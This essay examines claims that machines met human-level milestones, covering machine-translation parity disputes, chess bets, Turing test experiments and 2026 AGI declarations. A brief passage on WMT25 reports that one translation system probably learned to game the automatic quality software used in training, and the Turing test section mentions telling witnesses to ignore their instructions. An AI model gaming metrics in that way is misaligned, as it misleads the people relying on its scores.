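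The committee wanted support for basic research in computational linguistics, better ways to evaluate translations and tools to help human translators, and it did not recommend abandoning the subject. The government nevertheless drastically cut its funding for machine translation, well before the conventional start of the first AI winter in 1974. In 1968 the field's American society, the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics, dropped machine translation from its name.

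ALPAC was right about the systems of its time. Its statement about the future is harder to judge because it gave no date by which the prospects might change. In its economic argument, ALPAC also assumed that readers were mainly government agencies and scientists who could pay a translator, so the argument hardly covers people who want the gist of a foreign web page and would never pay for a translation.

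Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, argues that this later use changed the meaning of success. Early researchers measured how far a system fell short of 100% accuracy, whereas web users effectively measure how far it has risen above 0% and are happy with any translation that gives them the gist. The early standard was strict because a mistranslated intelligence document could cause a political crisis. Darwiche welcomes the change, provided that people notice it. He also predicted that the systems of 2017 would fail miserably on the early researchers' tests. Eight months later, Microsoft claimed to have met a standard close to the old one.

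### Microsoft's claim of parity

In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's neural translation system had reached the quality of professional human translators. Their test set, the Chinese–English news test from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), has about 2,000 sentences.

Their informal definition of parity was that a bilingual person judges the machine's translation equal in quality to a human one. Their working definition was that a system reaches parity if there is no statistically significant difference between people's scores for its translations and for human translations of the same test set.

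Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. They saw each sentence without the rest of the article. The scores of Microsoft's best systems did not differ significantly from those of translations the company had commissioned from professionals, and were significantly higher than those of crowdsourced translations by non-professionals.

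The statistical definition is flawed because failing to find a significant difference between two things, whether translations or anything else, does not show that they are equal. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of translations and prefer the human one in 58. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 13% of the time, so by the usual 5% threshold the difference is not significant and the machine has reached "parity". If raters instead compared 400 pairs and still preferred the human translation in 58% of them, chance would produce such a result less than once in 500 trials. The machine would then fall short of parity, even though the raters' preference was the same.

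A definition like this makes parity easier to claim when a test is small or noisy. In the smaller example, the data are compatible with a true preference for the human translation between about 48% and 68%. To support a claim of equality, the researchers would have to state in advance the largest difference they would ignore, then collect enough ratings to rule out anything larger.

Microsoft's test used far more than 100 comparisons, so it would probably have detected a large gap between the scores. The more serious doubt was whether those raters could see the differences that mattered when they judged those sentences one at a time.

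### The retests

Microsoft released its translations, so other researchers could test the same output. Two groups did so in 2018.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used professional translators as raters and only articles originally written in Chinese. The raters compared a human and a machine translation side by side, in some trials for single sentences and in others for whole documents. They judged adequacy (whether the translation conveys the meaning of the Chinese) and fluency (whether it reads as good English) separately. Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

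| Question | Text shown | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When the professionals judged adequacy from single sentences, they slightly favoured the machine, but the difference was not significant. By Microsoft's definition this was parity again, even with better raters and original Chinese texts. When they judged it from whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. Some errors are visible only across sentences, such as translating the same name in two different ways or using a pronoun that doesn't match the person mentioned earlier.

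Raters judged the human translations more fluent even when comparing them sentence by sentence. Microsoft's raters had scored only how well the translations conveyed the meaning, so the original test may not have detected the machine translations' lower fluency.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, looked at where the Chinese sentences came from. About half of the test set was English news that WMT's translators had put into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating it back. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the structure of its original, which makes it easier to translate back. Raters significantly preferred the human translations of sentences originally written in Chinese, but had no significant preference for those originally written in English. Toral and colleagues also found that professional translators agreed with each other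 more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations.

The retests don't point to a single decisive error. Showing raters whole documents reversed the result on adequacy in one study, and removing texts originally written in English reversed the overall result in the other. Using professional raters made differences easier to detect but did not by itself overturn the claim of parity. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), later written by members of both groups, reports that the professional translations also contained significantly fewer errors. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on raters' overall preferences.

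The critics accepted at least one claim of this kind. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), Toral used similar changes to re-evaluate results from WMT's 2019 contest in three translation directions. He rejected the claims of parity or better for English to Russian and German to English. For English to German, he accepted parity but rejected the claim that the machine was better than a human.

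### Where systems now beat the human reference

WMT has since adopted most of the critics' changes. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, in which every source text was originally written in the language it was translated from. Annotators saw each passage in the context of its document, and for most languages they were professional translators or linguists. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, they marked each error as minor or major, then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. For the other two, a formula calculated the score from the errors. The organisers also chose harder texts than before for news, speech and social media.

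Professional translation agencies supplied the human references, which covered 15 pairs. The organisers treated a difference as real if it was significant at the 5% level.

| Result in 2025 | Language pairs |
|---|---|
| Human reference alone in first place | English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese; Japanese to Chinese |
| Human reference level with the best systems | English to Korean |
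| At least one system significantly better | English to Bhojpuri, Chinese, Czech, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian; Czech to German and Ukrainian |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was best or tied for best in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Systems matched or beat the human reference in ten of 15 pairs, under conditions much closer to those the critics had asked for in 2018. This is strong evidence of progress, and the "significantly better" results don't depend on treating a failure to find a difference as proof of equality.

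However, a system can beat a human reference without translating well. In English to Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini came first with 9.8 points out of 100 against 9.6 for the human translation, and the organisers consider translation into Maasai largely unusable. In English to Russian, nine systems scored higher than the human reference, but two language models used as automatic judges had also given that reference the lowest average score of the 13 they assessed, so the agency may have supplied a mediocre translation. Kocmi and colleagues caution that their references may not get as much editing as published literature or sworn translations.

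A translation researcher who checked the English–Serbian results found that the annotators had made mistakes too, missing plainly wrong words and marking correct passages as errors, so she annotated 40 documents again. The human translation did better this time, matching GPT-4.1 and another leading system, but Gemini still clearly beat it.

Automatic scores were less trustworthy than human judgements. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system from the Chinese company Tencent, came first in all but one language pair according to software that estimates translation quality, but human annotators ranked it considerably lower. Its developers had used similar software to train it, so it had probably learned to produce translations that such software scores highly.

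The 2025 contest did not include Chinese to English, so none of this settles the 2018 claim. Given their results in other language pairs, today's systems may well match professionals in that direction too. But that would not make Microsoft's claim correct when the company made it, just as Deep Blue's victory came too late to meet Simon's deadline for chess.

The next contest will make comparisons with human translators harder. WMT (2026) plans to have annotators rate several translations of the same text side by side, an approach that *Contrastive ESA* (2026) sets out. WMT also encourages the translators who prepare references to start from machine output and correct it, and many language pairs will have no human reference. For a related task on the same data, any references will be machine translations that people have edited or that software has selected and reviewed. This may produce better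 references at a lower cost, but beating such a reference will not show how a system compares with a person working alone.

### Texts chosen because machines fail

*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) instead tests systems on short texts that volunteers submitted as ones leading systems translate badly. Each text comes with rules that a correct translation must satisfy, and a language model checks the translation against them. One example is the sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although the men's record shows that they are men.

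The first release contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages. On a harder selection of 911 texts, the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied all the rules in 37% to 44% of cases, depending on which model checked the translations. The human translations passed at least 90% of the time. This gap doesn't show how often machines fail on ordinary text, because volunteers could submit an example only if most of the systems failed it and their own translation passed.

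When the researchers gave language models the rules in advance, the models' average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. The models could nearly always produce an acceptable translation when told what the difficulty was, but they had rarely detected it on their own.

Human judges have a milder version of the same problem. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual annotators to rate translations of 317 of the texts, none of which the annotators had necessarily contributed. Without the rules, they gave the human translations an average of 81 points and Gemini's 77, a gap that might have passed for parity in a smaller study. After reading the rules, they gave the human translations 91 and Gemini's 68.

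## Chess and the Turing test: criteria met, meaning disputed

Disputes about machine translation centred on who rated the output and how much of it they saw. A chess match has a score, so there is much less room to dispute the result. In 1997, people could agree that a machine had beaten the world champion and still disagree about whether it had shown any intelligence. Researchers disagree both about whether machines have passed the Turing test and about what a pass would mean.

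### Levy's bet and the Fredkin Prize

In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess master, bet John McCarthy that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. Other AI researchers, including Donald Michie, joined McCarthy's side. The bet specified the player, the contest and the deadline, so it could be settled without judges. In 1978 Levy played Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, and won by 3½ points to 1½.

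Levy's predictions outside the bet were less careful. Before the bet ended, he wrote that he would still win if it ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He was right about the extra ten years, but only just, since the program Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in 1989. He was wrong about the champion. His 1978 win showed that programs were not yet as good as he was, but it was poor evidence of how fast they were improving.

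In 1980, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin set a higher target by funding the Fredkin Prize, which offered $100,000 to the makers of the first program to beat the reigning world champion. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996, but an improved version beat him 3½–2½ in May 1997, thirty years after Herbert Simon's deadline. Deep Blue's builders collected the prize.

The terms of the prize left some gaps. Chess had two rival world titles in 1997 and Kasparov held only one, although hardly anyone doubted that he was the strongest player alive. He also hinted that a person had helped the machine in the second game, and IBM did not give him the rematch he wanted. These objections did not change the verdict. Deep Blue's one-point margin over six games is weak evidence that it was the better player, but the prize required only a match win.

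### What Hofstadter and McCarthy said before and after

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, long before Deep Blue, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry.

In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he thought a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

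Hofstadter's speculation was false as originally worded, and he admitted his mistake without waiting for Deep Blue to win a whole match. He gave up his belief about chess but kept his standard for general intelligence, which was reasonable because Deep Blue could not talk about poetry or any other subject.

McCarthy is harder to judge. In 1968 he bet that a program would beat a master within ten years. In a 1997 review for the journal Science, he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. The result, he wrote, would have been some science but mostly very fast flies. He didn't deny that the machine played well, but he objected that its builders had pursued winning at the expense of understanding. He may have held that view all along, but we can't tell from the bet, which was only a prediction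 that a program would win.

### Turing's test and Turing's forecast

In his 1950 paper, Alan Turing described both a test and a forecast, and people often confuse them. The test compares two games. In one, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, and the man tries to pass as the woman. In the other, a machine takes the man's place. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often with the machine as with the man.

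Turing forecast in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) and *Who are you?* (2026) both point out that he did not offer these figures as a pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion he said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass. He may not have changed his mind, since fooling 30% of interrogators is much easier than fooling them as often as a person would.

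It isn't clear whether any program met the forecast by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, never awarded its silver medal, which required a program to fool half of the judges in the three-player game. That threshold was higher than Turing's 30%, so a program could have met his forecast without winning the medal.

In 2014 the organisers of a University of Reading contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing 33% of the judges that it was human. Temtsin and colleagues object that they had treated Turing's forecast as his criterion for passing. The forecast itself would have come true about fourteen years late. The chatbot also posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made the judges more forgiving of its limited conversation.

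### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first circulated in 2025) provides the best evidence that a machine has passed. Interrogators used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played four rounds as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

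The researchers prompted all the language models with the information that they were in a Turing test and some background, such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included the 1960s chatbot ELIZA to check that interrogators were paying attention. In a later study, every game lasted a full fifteen minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

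The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
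| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time. Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%. Under this criterion, as under Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, a system can pass because the study was too small to detect a real difference. LLaMa's 45% with the undergraduates comes from 108 games and is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 55%.

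GPT-4.5's pass does not depend on that definition, since its score was significantly above 50% in both groups. In a sense, interrogators could tell it apart from people, because reversing their answers would have made them right 73% of the time. But Turing asked how often the interrogator would go wrong, and by that standard a machine does more than enough if interrogators pick it as the human more often than they pick the real person.

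Turing's forecast has also come true, about 25 years late. Across both groups, interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 in 27% of games when it had a persona and in about 64% when it did not, both below the 70% in his forecast. The forecast was not demanding, however. ELIZA came close to meeting it with the Prolific participants, who identified it correctly in 73% of games. Eugene Goostman's 33% is therefore not far above what a 1960s program can achieve with some judges.

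### How time, prompts and judges change the result

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely than anyone before them. They ran both of his games, put the interrogator in a separate room from the other players and set no time limit. Interrogators told the man from the woman in 16 of 37 games, or 43%. They identified the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37, so it failed badly by Turing's own comparison of the two games.

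They suggest that short time limits may explain why other researchers' machines passed. Their own games against the machine averaged about fourteen minutes. But they found that a game's length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed in fifteen-minute games. LLaMa scored lower with Prolific participants in the longer games (56% instead of 65%), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

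The choice of model and prompt is a better explanation. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo partly because it was cheaper than GPT-4, and told it to answer in formal language and use no more than two sentences. GPT-4o also did poorly in San Diego, where it had no persona. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other language models, but a test of one old model restricted to short, formal answers is weak evidence for that.

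Their man-and-woman game is more useful because it supplies the benchmark Turing asked for. Interrogators in that game did no better than chance, which supports using 50% as a substitute, at least until somebody runs both games with a current model.

Results also differ in the two-player version of the test, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. *Who are you?* describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and correctly identified bots in only 60% of the games against them. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) found that GPT-4 with its best prompt passed in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in only 66%. Because the interrogator does not have to choose between a human and a machine, a suspicious one can call every partner a machine, so a score near 50% does not mean that a machine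 was as convincing as a person.

Judges also differ in how well they spot machines. The San Diego undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, possibly because they could ask fellow students about campus life, but they also did better with nearly every other type of question. In their 2023 study, Jones and Bergen found that people who knew more about language models were more accurate, but this did not hold in the three-party experiments. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions, though few tried either and most made small talk.

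*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes a Turing test held in Finland in May 2026 with no time limit. The researchers expected the machine to fail, and registered that prediction in advance, because Finnish makes up relatively little of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a great deal from the written language. The 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2 in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. Of these judges, 17 correctly identified which was the machine, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

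Many of the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They used this cue in 23 rounds of questions and were right in only 2, because the colloquial writer was usually the machine. Judges with more realistic expectations of the technology might have done much better. Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers in which a language model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

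The sample in Finland was small. Excluding undecided judges, the result is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 68%. The software gave the machine the rough length of the human's answer so that length would not give the machine away, which may have helped it. Still, the result is far below the 97% accuracy that Temtsin and colleagues found, and neither a short time limit nor a researcher's persona can explain it.

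ChatGPT had written the persona after Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to it and asked for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists. Benjamin Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT, a newer model, did work it out, but only when asked.

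All these tests used typed text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports that people classified about 73% of spoken dialogues correctly in its test, so passing in writing does not imply passing in speech. A written pass also does not decide Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor, which has its own rules.

### Is a raised bar an evasion or a correction?

Now that machines can pass the Turing test, some people say it was never about intelligence. They may be protecting a conclusion they like, but they may also have learned something about the test. The same two explanations apply to chess.

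*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the clearest argument that raising the bar for machine intelligence can correct a mistake. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, using a general ability that could also have been used to learn many other skills. It is therefore reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's chess, but not from the chess of a machine whose builders supplied the skill directly. In Chollet's view, people who complain of the AI effect mistake the intelligence of the researchers who wrote a program for a property of the program. Hernández-Orallo similarly credits the win over Kasparov to the team behind Deep Blue, helped by a powerful computer.

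Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. A critic could use this idea to dismiss any success by attributing the skill to the programmers or the training data. Chollet guarded against that by publishing his own benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in the same paper. He has an interest in people adopting it, but publishing it also gives others a standard to hold him to.

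Darwiche made a related argument about neural networks in 2017, writing that the main discovery of the preceding years was more about the tasks than the technology. Researchers had assumed that a machine had to represent knowledge about the world and reason with it to recognise objects or speech. But fitting a very flexible mathematical function to enough examples turned out to work reasonably well. Engineers had, in his words, "circumvented certain technical challenges instead of having solved them". He thought looser standards had also helped them, as in machine translation.

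Adnan Darwiche also claimed that the tasks neural networks had mastered barely exceeded what many animals can do. When a listener objected that no animal plays Go, he replied that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a Go champion, combined neural networks with search and other older techniques. That was a fair answer in 2017. But large language models are neural networks too, and they can pass for a student in a written chat, which no animal can do. His comparison with animals no longer holds, although his point that a machine can bypass an ability still might.

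The argument from chess is also weaker for language models. Hofstadter could dismiss Deep Blue as evidence of general intelligence because it could only play chess. A model that passes the Turing test can usually also write programs, translate and answer questions on most subjects. A critic may still say that it learned all this from an enormous amount of text and could not learn an unfamiliar skill as efficiently as a person. Researchers can test that claim by giving the model new tasks.

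Some psychological evidence suggests that people also raise the bar for a less respectable reason, to defend a special place for humanity, but the evidence is indirect. In experiments that Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published in 2023, people who learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. Santoro and Monin asked about being human, not about intelligence, and someone may reasonably answer by naming whatever sets people apart from the machines they have just read about. The ratings also do not show that anybody abandoned a test they had previously accepted.

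The most helpful evidence would be what people said before the result. Hofstadter had written why he thought chess mattered, so his later change of mind can be compared with those reasons. In 2023, when the best GPT-4 prompt fell short of the human score, Jones and Bergen wrote that intelligence in the narrow sense was not enough to pass the Turing test, and they valued the test as a measure of communication and deception. After GPT-4.5 passed, they suggested that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence, which could look like a convenient retreat without that earlier record. Chollet had also rejected the test in 2019, arguing that it relies on unreliable judges with no clear definition of intelligence.

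A critic who cited chatbots' failures at the Turing test as proof that machines cannot think should accept a pass as at least some evidence that they can. If only failures count, the critic was never using the test to find out whether machines can think.

An experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers would ask people what task would convince them that a machine was intelligent, and why, and later tell them that a machine had done it. Half the participants would also learn how the machine worked. If people withdrew their criterion mainly when they learned that the machine had used a shortcut, that would suggest correction. Evasion would be the better explanation if they withdrew it just as often without knowing how the machine worked.

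## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

Deep Blue and GPT-4.5 met criteria that other people had written down years earlier. In 2026 several prominent people declared that AGI had arrived, and some of them named no criterion. Researchers and companies had already published a number of definitions, and some systems count as AGI under one definition but not under another.

### Definitions of AGI

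Researchers had goals of this kind long before they had the name. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, AGI became the label of a small group who kept this ambition during the slump of the 1990s. One of them, Ben Goertzel, says that anyone who talked about building thinking machines then was taken for "a nutcase". The new term relabelled the field's original goal, which plain "AI" no longer conveyed. The group did not treat human ability as the endpoint, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

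Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the idea a mathematical form in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measured it with a weighted sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. A 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent that excels at a single complicated game but fails elsewhere gets a low score. The formula sets no passing score, and nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no procedure can find K for every environment.

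OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). The Charter does not say how to count kinds of work or who would count them. Fortune (2026) described the definition differently, as covering *all* economically valuable work, done as well as or better than people do it. That version requires AI to do more kinds of work, but only to match people at each.

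OpenAI has also defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) which humans this means, what the systems should be smarter at, and which tools they may use.

The definition of AGI mattered most in practice in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, a major investor, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. In a 2023 agreement, the companies reportedly defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a narrow product, or lose money on a highly intelligent system. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI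 by OpenAI.

By September 2026 that safeguard no longer applied. When reporters asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Brockman could therefore say what he liked about AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights or having to convince a panel.

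Other definitions came from researchers who wanted something they could measure. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) separates the breadth of a system's abilities from how well it performs. A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and the paper put ChatGPT one level lower, as an "emerging" AGI. Using levels avoids a single threshold for AGI, but it also allows almost anyone to say that AGI of some kind already exists.

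In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten abilities worth 10% each, which they measured with tasks adapted from human psychological tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and a system with that gap cannot score above 90% overall.

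DeepMind researchers, including Legg, proposed a similar scheme in March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), they listed ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and suggested testing AI systems on all ten.

### Who declared what

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had already declared in 2023 that AGI was here, on the grounds that language models could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas says pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were "barely articulate" (in Musser's words) but general.

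*AGI/ASI Frontiers* (Observatory Agent Phenomenology, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, as telling the podcaster Lex Fridman on 23 March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." Huang was working from the premise that an AI able to build a company worth $1 billion would qualify. This gives sceptics some basis for testing the claim, since they can ask which company an AI has built. But an AI might be described as "able to" build such a company without having done so, and in a boom a start-up can reach that valuation mainly through investors' enthusiasm.

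OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added that "it might be about this model". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, so this was a senior executive's opinion, although many headlines attributed it to the company.

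Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said Astra, its predecessor or its successor would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold". He had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but said it "hasn't played out like that at all".

His earlier statements make the September claim look less arbitrary. In the spring he said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI". *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI* (2026) records his estimate, some months before the launch, that OpenAI was 80% of the way there, and his explanation that its models were smart but "not fully connected to the world". Astra's main new ability was to operate ordinary software by itself, which is a large part of what he had said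 was missing, but it still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

On 6 September Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI and said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, according to The Free Press Journal. This time he gave no definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat".

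TechSpot (2026) remarked that Huang sounded as if he were just trying to sell more chips. Huang's commercial interest is obvious, but investors do not seem to have found the post very informative. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, explains that the market did not care because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

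### The argument in Nature

The most careful case that AGI had arrived came from academics. In early 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego argued in Nature that AI already had human-level general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of ability. It does not require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike mind, and no person is perfect or masters everything.
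2. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, because nobody can inspect another person's understanding directly.
3. Language models hold open-ended conversations, pass the Turing test and solve hard problems in many fields.
4. The best explanation of this behaviour in a person would be general intelligence, so it is also the best explanation in a machine.

Critics mostly dispute the last step. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of a reply in Nature by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In an experiment from the 1960s, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including photographs they had never seen, but few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

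The pigeons had mastered only one task, however, and Chen and colleagues rely on the breadth of what language models can do. A more relevant study cited in the reply compared how people and language models judge news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people but used different criteria, and they answered confidently when people withheld judgement because there was little evidence. This is a weakness in a system that is supposed to have good judgement. But the researchers found it by observing the models' behaviour, which suggests that the remedy is a better test of behaviour and that examining the underlying process may not be necessary.

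Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that companies can train systems to do well on benchmarks, so systems with high scores may not do as well in real use. They illustrate this with the Turing test and the 2014 chatbot Eugene Goostman. That example is outdated, because GPT-4.5 has since passed a stricter version of the test.

Their economic evidence is also weaker than it looks. They cite 2023 studies of how much work AI could do, an estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a 2025 finding that few firms reported meaningful returns. The 2023 studies reveal little about what the models of 2026 can do. Low returns could mean that the systems are unreliable, as the reply suggests, or that firms are slow to reorganise their work around capable systems.

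### Who has redefined AGI?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that recent claims that AGI has arrived depend on "redefining what AGI has historically meant". They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they see "no evidence that the original standards have been met".

The charge does not fit Chen and colleagues very well. Turing proposed his test decades before anyone spoke of AGI, so it cannot have been invented to suit language models. It may be a poor test of general intelligence, but that is a different complaint. The Charter's economic definition departs from early research usage, as the reply says of economic definitions in general, but OpenAI adopted it in 2018, well before it had a product that could plausibly meet it.

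The charge fits Brockman better, because his own company had published a standard and he did not apply it. Applying it would have required evidence that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step workflows. Without human success rates on the same tasks, these scores cannot show that Astra outperforms people.

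TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch did not include one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. On a benchmark of economically weighted tasks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored roughly 80 Elo points (a rating based on head-to-head comparisons) lower than the model it replaced. None of this proves that Astra falls short of the Charter's definition, but the evidence published at the launch did not show that Astra had met it. Calling AGI a "spiritual concept" removes the need to show that a model meets the definition.

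The critics' appeal to the original meaning of AGI also has problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which depends entirely on the rewards an agent collects, not on how the agent works inside. This is hard to reconcile with their own objection to judging intelligence by behaviour. The definition also has no threshold, so a system can score higher or lower than another but cannot fail to meet it.

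Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus himself of moving the goalposts. He helped to develop the scored definition of 2025, but answered Huang by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence. Marcus and Brundage published those tasks at the end of 2024, before the scored definition appeared, which counts against the accusation. It is still fair to say that he has endorsed two standards of different difficulty, and could cite the harder one if a system met the easier one.

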